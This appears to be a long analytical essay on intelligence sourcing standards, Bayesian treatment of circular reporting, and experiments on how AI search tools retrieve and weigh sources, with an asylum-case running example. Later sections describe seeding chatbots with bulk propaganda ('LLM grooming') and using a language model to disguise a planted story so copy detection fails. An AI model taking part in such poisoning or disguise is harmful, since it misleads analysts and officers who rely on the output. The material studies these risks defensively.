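In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts judged how likely information was to be accurate for all 36 combinations of letter and number, each at two levels of classification, and then judged ten again. The more the letter and number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. The samples were small, though each analyst made over 70 judgments.

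This is a problem for the code, because the main reason to have two scales is that the letter and number can conflict. The analyst and a colleague would probably disagree on a D2 report from the state broadcaster, for example.

Irwin and Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), argue that such scales hide subjective judgments instead of guiding them. They recommend that analysts estimate a numerical probability that a piece of information is accurate and revise it as they learn more. The estimate would still be subjective, but someone could later compare it with what turned out to be true. The source descriptors in Directive 206 avoid the problems of a two-part grade, but there seem to be no comparable experiments on whether different readers draw the same conclusions from the same descriptor.

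### Open sources, resold data and AI tools

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard that applies Directive 206 to open sources. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was never public, and also covers analysis that combines open and secret sources. Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for open-source investigators, quotes the standard's main provisions.

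The standard distinguishes publicly available information, such as a newspaper article, from commercially available information, such as a satellite image that a company sells. Any reader who wants to check a claim can open the article but may have to pay for the image.

Companies often resell information that they did not produce. Suppose a firm collects the exiles' posts, translates them by machine, estimates where each author was and sells the result as a "conflict feed". Under ICS 206-01, an analyst who cites the feed should also state who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and what the firm added or changed. Readers should know that the locations came from the firm's software and not from the exiles, because the estimates could be wrong even if the posts are genuine.

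The 2017 version did not mention AI, but analysts must now cite the AI tools they use. Pangea Research explains that the citation should give enough detail for a reader to evaluate the tool's contribution, because the output depends on the model version, the prompt and the settings. A similar rule applies to software that identifies objects in images, for which the reader would need to know the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold for reporting a match.

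*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's example of a descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, which requests a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This is better than no disclosure, but it would not help a reader much, because it does not identify the articles the platform retrieved or show whether they support the report.

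Pangea Research reads ICS 206-01 as treating AI tools as sources. The EU's guide for judges, by contrast, regards search engines as ways of reaching sources. The two views are compatible if the analyst cites the tool for the search and the summary, and the underlying report for each fact. Directive 206 seems to require this anyway, since an AI summary is almost never the most original source. The danger is that an analyst will cite only the tool and believe that this is enough.

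Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any rapidly changing source that contributed to the product's conclusions. An AI answer seems to fit that description, so a careful analyst would save the answer, the prompt and the retrieved passages.

The rules may change again. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, who oversees open-source intelligence across the US agencies, described the standard as the first of several updates. In spring 2026, ODNI's official list of these rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, carried a notice that all of them were under review.

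### How far US agencies use AI

By 2024, the CIA's open-source unit had launched an internal ChatGPT-style tool to give analysts better access to open sources, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026 that the CIA had produced an intelligence report without human involvement. Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. The agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026).

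The CIA's leaders want to adopt AI quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that Director John Ratcliffe argued the agency should not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. But according to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts are still working out how to evaluate and cite what AI tools produce, so ICS 206-01 evidently has not settled those questions in practice.

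The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, has gone further with labels. In a Breaking Defense article that Station HYPO reposted, the agency's head, Whitworth, describes a template that shows readers which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. A similar template for text could show separately whether a machine found the sources, chose among them, summarised them or drew the conclusion. A report by an analyst who used AI only to find documents would then have a different label from one that copied the AI's answer.

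Public accounts do not show how often US analysts rely on AI to find sources, or how much of their finished work contains generated text. The CIA has produced its first machine-written report, but its subject may have been simple.

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published several articles in 2026 on how AI affects intelligence analysis. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so an intelligence service collects the information and interprets it for the policymaker. On this view, an analyst who uses an AI search tool delegates part of the job again, and needs the tool to give an account of its sources and their weaknesses, roughly as the policymaker needs the analyst to.

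In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is more concerned about speed. Digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, Edmondson argues, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding or hold back a judgment. According to Edmondson, this rarely causes an immediate error. If that is right, an agency that counted mistakes in its AI-assisted products could find very few even while its analysts were losing these abilities. The argument is hard to test, because the damage would appear late and could have other causes.

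*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries instead that US intelligence could become obsolete before it notices unless it changes radically. Both could be right, since an agency might adopt AI too slowly while individual analysts trust it too much.

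### Rewriting an AI answer

Suppose the analyst asks an AI tool whether the militia still takes orders from the capital, and it generates this:

> The militia remains under central government control. Its commanders have publicly reaffirmed their loyalty, and experts describe a clear chain of command.

The answer links to the state broadcaster and the think tank study. Both links work, and both sources contain roughly what the second sentence attributes to them. A version that meets Directive 206 might read:

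> The militia probably still takes orders from the capital. The government-controlled state broadcaster showed three militia commanders pledging loyalty on 3 October.¹ Two exiles posted in September that one garrison had refused orders; they left the province last year and do not explain how they know.² A think tank study describes a chain of command through the interior ministry, but its interviews predate the change of government.³ Source summary: This judgment depends mainly on the broadcaster's footage, which is recent but probably staged. The exiles' posts conflict with it, and we have nothing that corroborates either. The study is the most careful source but may be out of date. We have no independent account from inside the province since the change of government.

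The first endnote would give the broadcaster's name, the title and date of the programme, an identifier for the saved recording, and its classification. ICS 206-01 would also require the analyst to cite the AI tool, its version and the prompt if any of the tool's output remained in the text.

To write the second version, the analyst had to search again for the exiles' posts, which the tool had left out, and open the study to find out when its interviews took place. Complying with Directive 206 is mostly this kind of research. A model could also generate the second version, including its descriptors, without anyone having checked anything, and it would look just as careful.

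The rewritten answer also makes its weakness easier to see. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 55%, and it is doubtful that a staged ceremony and an old study justify that much. A colleague who read the source summary might persuade the analyst to change "probably" to "roughly even chance".

### What would carry over to a court

An asylum officer could use much of this. A good descriptor would show what an anonymous source did in the area without naming anyone. That information was missing in *Sufi and Elmi*. A source summary would also help a judge see at once that the NGO's report on the police unit conflicts with the ministry's.

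The endnotes in an intelligence product are useful because readers with the right clearance can look up the sources in a classified system. The woman's lawyer has no such access, and an identifier is of very little use without the document. Directive 206 even requires agencies to remove the sourcing from a product before they release it to the public. Under the reasoning in *Alace and Canpelli*, by contrast, both the applicant and the judge would need sufficient access to the sources.

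An asylum authority relying on a published intelligence assessment might therefore have a confident judgment with no sources attached. An AI tool searching the open web could easily retrieve such an assessment and rank it highly because it is clearly written and comes from a government. A judge following the European Court's approach would find it hard to give the assessment much weight.

The one-year minimum for keeping records is also too short, as is the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. A court version of the rule would have to require keeping records until the last appeal is over.

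Under Directive 203's probability scale, an analyst would call the risk of almost 13% in the woman's case "very unlikely", although it is above the one-in-ten chance in *Cardoza-Fonseca*. An asylum officer who read that serious harm was "very unlikely" might refuse a claim that the law would allow. Any tool that uses this scale for asylum work should give the percentages as well as the words.

The requirement to assess alternatives would transfer better, since it would help to keep a well-founded dissenting report from dropping out of a summary.

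### Do the standards make analysis more accurate?

There is little evidence on whether sourcing rules make analysis more accurate. ODNI has to review samples of the agencies' products against Directive 203 and report the findings to Congress, but a high score mainly shows that analysts followed the standards, and a well-sourced product can still reach a wrong conclusion. No published experiment seems to have compared how often analysts are right with and without the sourcing rules.

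Whether a product meets the standards is hard to measure. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had fifteen trained raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. A single rater's scores had poor reliability. Averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three. An agency checking AI-generated reports against Directive 203 would face the same problem and would need several people, or perhaps several models that don't share the same faults, to score each one.

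In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes measured accuracy directly by comparing 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, though they tended to be underconfident. These results are encouraging about professional analysts, but the study had no comparison group working without standards, so it can't show what the standards contributed. It also concerned forecasts, which are easier to score than background facts because an analyst may never find out whether an event like the exiles' mutiny happened.

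The case for the sourcing rules is stronger if their purpose is to help readers find mistakes. Readers can challenge the judgment that the militia "remains under the control of the central government" only if they can see that it depends on a staged ceremony. They also need time to look, and Edmondson worries that they will have less of it. An agency could measure the benefit fairly cheaply by planting errors in AI-assisted drafts, giving half of the reviewers full source descriptors and the other half bare links, and counting the errors each group finds.

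## Why many agreeing reports can amount to one

Suppose the analyst now finds five reports of a mutiny at a garrison in the border province: the exiles' posts, a news agency story, a UN bulletin, a newspaper article and an entry in a commercial conflict feed. Under Directive 206, the analyst should trace each one to its origin. This is slow work, but simple probability shows that the reports' origins can matter more than their number.

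### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of one in five, or 20%. How far a report should change the odds depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The top line is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, and the bottom line is the same probability if the claim were false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

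new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The state broadcaster would probably call the garrison loyal whether or not it had mutinied, so that report has a ratio close to 1. If the broadcaster admitted a mutiny, that report would have a high ratio, so even a biased source can provide strong evidence when it reports something against its own interests.

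The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives an example from medicine. Among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Readers could have predicted a company's favourable conclusion fairly safely, so it should move them less. (Companies may also have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the gap is not all bias.)

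### Five reports of a mutiny

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Before reading anything, the analyst puts the odds of a mutiny at 1 to 4. Each of the five outlets would report a mutiny 60% of the time if one had happened and 20% of the time if not, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

If the five reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 five times. The odds become 243 to 4, a probability of about 98%. If the other four outlets copied the exiles' posts, the analyst multiplies by 3 only once, and the same five documents give odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

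| Independent origins behind the five reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a mutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 | 98% |

Two reports are independent, in the sense used here, if one doesn't make the other more likely once we hold fixed whether the mutiny happened. Good observers tend to agree even when their reports are independent, because they are observing the same thing. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

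Usually the analyst does not know whether the outlets copied each other. Suppose there was a 10% chance, before any of them published, that the other four would repeat whatever the first one did. It is tempting to take a few points off the 98%, but the correct calculation is

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 6.4

which gives a probability of only 62%. Five independent outlets would all report a real mutiny just 8% of the time, while five outlets that copy would do so 60% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore itself a sign of copying, and even a slight suspicion of copying should make the analyst much less confident.

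### Ways for reports to share an origin

Circular reporting can happen in several ways. The EUAA calls it "round tripping" when secondary sources cite each other instead of the original. Its example of false corroboration is two newspapers that rely on the same news agency. Such copying is often careless, but a government can also plant a story in several places to make it appear confirmed. Circular reporting misled intelligence services before the 2003 Iraq war.

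Finding the original document does not always solve the problem, because two original documents can rest on the same witness. The EUAA calls an eyewitness the primary source and the first organisation to document the eyewitness's account the original source. Two research units might each interview the same shopkeeper about the police in the woman's capital and publish separate reports without copying each other.

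AI search probably makes circular reporting harder to notice. Passages with similar wording get similar scores, so if one copy of a report is among the top ten passages, the other copies are likely to be there too, and they may displace a report with a different origin.

### What silence is worth

A missing report also has a likelihood ratio. In another hypothetical example, an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that guards at a certain prison beat detainees. Monitors would report such abuse 90% of the time in an open country and 20% of the time in a closed one, and they never make false reports.

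In the open country, the probability of silence is 10% if guards are beating detainees and 100% if they are not. Silence therefore lowers the odds of abuse from even to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. In the closed country, the probability of silence is 80% even if guards are beating detainees, so the odds fall only to 4 to 5, a probability of about 44%. Although the officer has found nothing in either country, she should be fairly reassured about the prison in the open country and hardly at all about the one in the closed country.

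This assumes that the officer would have found any report that existed. If the search tool finds an existing report only 70% of the time, the chance that the officer sees a report of real abuse in the open country falls from 90% to 63%. An empty result then leaves a 27% probability of abuse, three times as high as before. An officer can't interpret "no reports found" without some idea of how often the tool misses existing reports.

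Silence also matters when the tool does find reports. Suppose ten independent outlets cover the border province, and only five report a mutiny. Each silent outlet halves the odds of a mutiny, since it would have stayed silent 40% of the time if there had been one and 80% if there had not. The probability of a mutiny is then about 65%, compared with 98% if the analyst counts only the five reports. But a search for "mutiny" returns only the outlets that mention one, so the analyst may never think to count the other five.

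### Can a follower add weight?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about experts. If most experts agree, should a novice side with the majority? Goldman argues that this depends on how they came to agree, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the claim, X the fact that the guru believes it, and Y the fact that a follower does. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

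[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand fraction is the value of the guru's belief alone. Blind followers agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1 for each of them, and even a thousand add nothing.

A follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru can still add no weight. Someone who accepts 40% of the guru's claims, regardless of whether they are true, has a fraction of 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add weight, a follower must be more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. This might happen if the follower also witnessed the event, or considered objections the guru had missed and found answers to them. When experts disagree, a small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable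 or less dependent on each other.

Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle that dependent agreement adds nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they depend on what the novice knows. A follower's trust can also be informative. For example, people who defer to a weather forecaster may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting.

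Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that the officer thinks the NGO reporting on the police unit is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the unit has no staff, either kind of NGO would report this 60% of the time. If the unit does have staff, a careful NGO would wrongly report that it has none 10% of the time, and a careless one 30%. The average error rate is 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 3, and prior odds of 1 to 4 that the unit has no staff become a probability of 43%.

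Now a UN body repeats the claim. It has checked nothing about the police unit, but it knows the NGO well and repeats every report by careful NGOs and none by careless ones. The officer learns that the NGO is careful, which raises the ratio to 6 and the probability to 60%.

Goldman's formula gives the same answer. For the officer, the probability that the UN body would repeat the NGO's report is 50% if the report is true and 25% if it is false, because a false report is more likely to come from a careless NGO. The right-hand fraction is therefore 2. So Coady's objection seems to leave the formula intact and to show that we can't assume the fraction is 1 just because someone repeated a claim without checking it.

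Coady's reply works only if the officer is unsure about the NGO and the UN body knows more about it. If the officer already knew that the UN body considered the NGO careful, the repetition would add nothing.

Jennifer Lackey defended dependent agreement more broadly in a 2013 paper, which Barnett discusses. Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it "autonomously", meaning that they assess its reliability and watch for evidence against it. Lackey argues that autonomous followers add weight even if their belief rests entirely on the source. People who parrot the source add none, but Lackey attributes this to their irrationality and thinks we need no separate principle about dependence.

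Barnett's counterexample involves people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it walks. The method is right 90% of the time, and they never misapply it. If a million of them say that a chicken is male, we should be 90% confident, just as we would be if only one had said so. None of them is irrational or has copied anyone, so the extra reports must add no weight because of some kind of dependence.

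Barnett proposes asking whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we were already certain that Chad would give the same answer as Beth, his answer adds nothing to hers. Lackey's reply therefore works only if the follower might have disagreed. Suppose the UN bulletin's editors pass on every true report of a mutiny and stop half of the false ones. Their repetition of a report then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the report is true from 43% to 60%. But if the editors check every report and never reject one, their checking adds nothing.

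For country reports, Barnett's test seems the most useful, because it directs attention to how often an organisation rejects the claims it receives, which one could investigate. The test also applies to AI summaries. Barnett imagines Dawn, who asks three reliable friends a question and adopts the most popular answer. Dawn may be right more often than any of the friends, but anyone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, an AI summary of five reports is not a sixth report, though it could look like one if somebody published it and another tool retrieved it.

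### What a search tool would have to record

To support this kind of reasoning, a tool would need to record who witnessed the event, who first published the account, who repeated it and whether they checked it. It should record this for each claim, not just for each document, because a UN report might rely on one NGO for its paragraph on the police unit and on the UN's own staff for its chapter on prisons.

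Many documents do not give the source of a claim, so the tool would also need to record overlap between them. Shared wording and identical figures suggest copying, and shared mistakes suggest it strongly. If three reports misspell a commander's name in the same way, they probably have a common origin. Overlap does not prove copying, though, because two journalists at the same press conference will quote the same sentence. Translation can also hide copying completely, and comparing texts would not reveal a shared method like the one in Barnett's chicken example. It would therefore be better for the tool to group suspected copies and show the earliest first than to delete the later ones, since one of them may contain a genuine check.

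Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, tested retrieval on transplant patients' questions, using handbooks from several institutions. Their system labels how the sources relate to each other instead of marking each answer as right or wrong. They found that better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested. Similar labels could alert an officer that the NGO and the ministry disagree, but where sources agree, the officer would also need to know whether they share an origin.

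The tool should also record each source's access, such as whether it had people in the area and whether they could speak freely. Without this, nobody can estimate how likely a source was to notice and report an abuse, so nobody can sensibly weigh its reports or its silence. The Home Office lists the sources it consulted for each CPIN as well as those it cited. Software could list both automatically, which would help an officer interpret silence.

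### What the calculations leave out

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios, so it would be better to try a range of values than to have a tool display "43%" beside a claim, which would look far more precise than it was. With a ratio of 2 instead of 3, five independent reports give 89% and five copies give 33%. The figures change, but the analyst still has good reason to find out whether the reports are independent or copied.

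The examples also treat each claim as either true or false, whereas police protection is a matter of degree and may differ between districts. Reports that seem to conflict may describe different places or times. The NGO could be right that the unit had no staff last spring even if the newspaper's photographs of later arrests are genuine. In that case, multiplying likelihood ratios for and against "the police protect the minority" would give a precise figure for a claim that is badly framed because it doesn't specify place, time or degree.

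A government that knows analysts look for copied text can easily use a language model to rewrite a planted story in ten different styles. The texts would then overlap little, and a tool that relied on overlap to detect copying could count that story as ten independent reports.

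## Experiments on which sources AI search selects and believes

The calculations above assume that the analyst has the reports. With an AI search tool, a report may be missing from the summary because the collection doesn't contain it, the software ranked it too low for the model to process, or the model processed it but left it out. The summary looks much the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

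A simple measure of the collection is coverage, the share of relevant reports it contains. The list of relevant reports has to come from an independent source, perhaps country specialists, because a tool can't list reports it doesn't have.

To measure whether a ranking favours a group of sources, one can divide the group's share of the retrieved passages by its share of the relevant passages in the collection. If the ministry wrote a quarter of the relevant passages about the police unit but six of the ten retrieved, its selection ratio is 0.60/0.25, or 2.4. A ratio of 1 means that the ranking neither favours nor disfavours the ministry.

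For the last stage, a tester can change one thing about a source, keep everything else the same, and see how often the answer changes. Suppose 80% of runs produce the answer that the unit works when the ministry's passage comes first, and 50% do when the NGO's comes first. The order of the passages then has an effect of 30 percentage points.

Losses at the three stages compound. If a collection has 80% of the relevant reports, the search passes half of those to the model, and the model mentions half of what it receives, then a relevant report has a 20% chance of reaching the officer. A model that mentioned every relevant report it received would raise this only to 40%. Most of the experiments below nevertheless concern the model, probably because that stage is the easiest to test.

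### When the collection has a gap

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system on a curated archive of 947 documents about AI policy. Although the subject is not asylum, the set-up is similar, with questions about particular countries and a closed collection of mostly official documents.

One question was about the public sector's expected role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. The archive had no documents on this, so the software retrieved passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model presented their contents as South Korean policy. Another question was about a 2026 US defence act, which the archive also lacked. The software retrieved the acts of earlier years, and some versions of the system gave their provisions the wrong year.

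The same thing could easily happen with country reports. A report on police protection units in a neighbouring country uses nearly the same words as one on the woman's country, so it would score almost as high. Designers could prevent many such errors by filtering by country before searching. This would not help with a regional report covering five countries unless someone had labelled each passage by country.

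Mathur and colleagues found the wrong-country error in only a few cases and did not report a rate. In similar cases the model responded that it lacked relevant documents and correctly identified the country each passage was about. They used a small, seven-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might make the mistake less often. The study shows that the error happens, but an asylum authority can't use it to estimate how common the error would be.

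### Propaganda where little else exists

A tool that searches the open web has a much larger collection, but it still has gaps, and anyone can publish something to fill them.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on how ten leading chatbots handled false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of responses, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. The network had published about 3.6 million articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the sites do no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a claim that appears across the network may have a single origin.

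NewsGuard's explanation was "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that language models learn them in training or chatbots find them through search.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a re-test in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, came to a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025, the researchers entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four did both.

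The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, with details too specific for anyone to have debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 links, and the prompts based on obscure stories produced the other 20. None of the 96 responses about the three well-known claims linked to a Pravda site.

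The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts and for mixing up responses that repeated a claim with responses that flagged it. The second criticism appears to conflict with the breakdown in The Decoder, because that breakdown has a separate category for claims that the chatbots identified as disinformation.

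The re-test is more transparent than NewsGuard's study, but 13 prompts are very few, and the 32 responses to each are not independent. The re-test also doesn't rule out deliberate seeding. Anyone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish where little else exists, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a likely target for hostile states. Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures come from stories that spread widely by other means and some from direct attempts to corrupt the systems. The two explanations seem compatible.

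The 5% average is not a reliable guide to the risk for an asylum officer. Few people have written about whether a particular police unit in a particular capital has any staff, so that question is more like the obscure prompts than the well-known ones. A response can also do damage without endorsing a false claim. Of the 30 responses that linked to a Pravda site without supporting its claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Asylum law requires officers to take a well-founded minority account seriously, so a tool that presents propaganda as a minority account could mislead them.

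Prompt injection is a separate danger and needs its own defences.

### The language of the question

The search can also favour some relevant passages over others, partly because of language. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, using questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. Their benchmark, BordIRlines, has 720 questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. For each question, software retrieved ten Wikipedia passages. In some runs it searched only in the language of the question, and in others also in English and the languages of the other claimants.

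When passages were available in several languages, the software favoured the language of the question. With one embedding model, passages in that language were 1.29 times as likely to be retrieved as passages in other languages, and with another they were 1.64 times as likely. For questions in English, about 94% of the retrieved passages were in English. An officer who types a question in English may therefore see almost nothing from a collection's Arabic or Spanish sources, even if the tool officially covers them. Designers could translate the question, search each language separately and reserve some of the ten places in the results for each.

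Li and colleagues then tested how the passages affected the answers of several models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command-R. These models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A consistency score measured whether a model named the same country whatever the language of the question. Another score measured how much its answers changed when the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory.

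Retrieving passages only in the question's language lowered GPT-4o's consistency by 5.8 points but raised Command-R's by 8.8. Retrieving in all the relevant languages generally made answers more consistent, raising Command-R's score by 17.2 points, and reduced the language bias more than single-language retrieval did. When the researchers supplied passages in a language other than the question's, the bias reversed, so the passages were clearly influencing the answers.

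A consistent answer can still be wrong. A model that always named the same claimant would get a perfect consistency score. Wikipedia is also an unusually mild test, because its rules require neutrality. Government newspapers in two rival countries would presumably differ far more than two editions of Wikipedia.

A case study of the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, shows that the language of a question can change the answer even when the retrieved passage is the same. Without any passages, GPT-4o named Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and China when asked in Chinese. In a test that required citations, the software retrieved the same neutral English passage for every language. GPT-4o still named Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in Chinese, and it interpreted the passage to support each answer. An officer who checked only whether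 the passage existed would have found nothing wrong with either answer.

### Better ranking without better answers

Mathur and colleagues tested whether answers improve when the search ranks relevant passages higher. They retrained their search software on questions about AI policy and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages over the questions. The score rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75.

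Retraining the search did not improve the answers. On 300 questions, the same model had an accuracy score of 0.605 with the original search, 0.580 with the retrained search, and 0.581 with no documents. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.777 without documents or web access, but it may have been trained on some of the published articles that the questions came from.

The researchers point to gaps in the archive, since a better search for a missing document may only find a more convincing substitute. But their figures suggest another explanation too. The system gave the model twenty passages per question, and the retrained software found only about half of the known relevant passages within its top twenty, compared with 59% for the original. The ranking had improved at the very top and got worse at the depth that the model actually used. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the retrained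 software, because the researchers chose which passages to label from the original software's results.)

The study is therefore weak evidence against better retrieval in general, but it shows that an authority should not accept a vendor's retrieval score as proof of better answers, particularly if the score covers only the top few results and the model receives twenty.

### What makes a passage convincing to a model

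Suppose the ministry's statement and the NGO's report both reach the model. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment on what happens next. They used GPT-4 to generate contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web pages that answered yes or no. They then gave a model one passage from each side and made it choose an answer. A passage's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agreed with it:

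win rate = contests in which the answer matched the passage / all contests the passage entered

The researchers ran each contest in both orders, because order can affect the answer. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Passages more similar to the question had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4. The researchers also tested edited passages. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question substantially raised the win rate, even though it gave no new evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered the win rate.

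If this still holds, similarity gives a passage an advantage in both the search and the answer. But the exception for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models may not have this weakness. The experiment also left out each page's address, date and headings, so the models often couldn't tell who had published a passage. It shows how models responded to relevance and style, but is weak evidence of how they would treat a named ministry or NGO.

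Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, looked at conflicts between a passage and what the model had learned in training. They asked each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies:

score = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

A model that always copied the passage would score 100% on the half of the test with correct passages and 0% on the half with incorrect ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 all relied too heavily on the passages. Prompting GPT-4o to weigh the passage against its own knowledge raised its score by up to 24 points.

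That instruction seems good for trivia, but it could backfire with background facts. A model may have learned from older articles that the capital's police unit was working. If it then gave its training data more weight than the NGO's report from last spring, it would reject the report because the information in it was new.

### Conflicts with more than one good answer

These experiments assume that one side is right. For country reports, a tool often has to present several accounts and also leave out false ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests both at once with RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, where the answer differs for the basketball player and the professor. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents. About 3.8 of these support a valid answer, and the rest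 are irrelevant or contain an error that the researchers inserted.

A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| One copy of the model per document, then a debate | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

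In the debate method, each copy of the model first answers from its own document. Another step summarises the answers, and the copies can then revise theirs. This makes information found in only one document more likely to influence the final answer, though the method improved scores by only two to six points.

The researchers also ran a smaller test with two valid answers and no false documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. When Llama received all the documents in one prompt, its performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because it tended to leave out the answer with less support. This failure would matter most in the woman's case. False documents did far more harm. When two valid answers had one supporting document each, performance fell by 46% as the number of false documents rose.

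A human might have struggled as well, because the researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date in a real one, which often left no clue in the text. Real propaganda usually has an identifiable publisher and a motive, which a good system could take into account.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that different kinds of disagreement call for different answers. Trained annotators read the search results for 458 questions and sorted each set into one of five types. The last column of the table below shows how each type might apply to the reports on the police unit.

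| Type | Questions | What the answer should do | The police unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | Every report agrees that the ministry created a unit |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | The NGO and the newspaper describe different districts |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Present the sides neutrally | They disagree on whether a few arrests amount to protection |
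| Outdated information | 62 | Give priority to the newest information | The unit had no staff in spring but has some now |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source | The newspaper staged its photographs |

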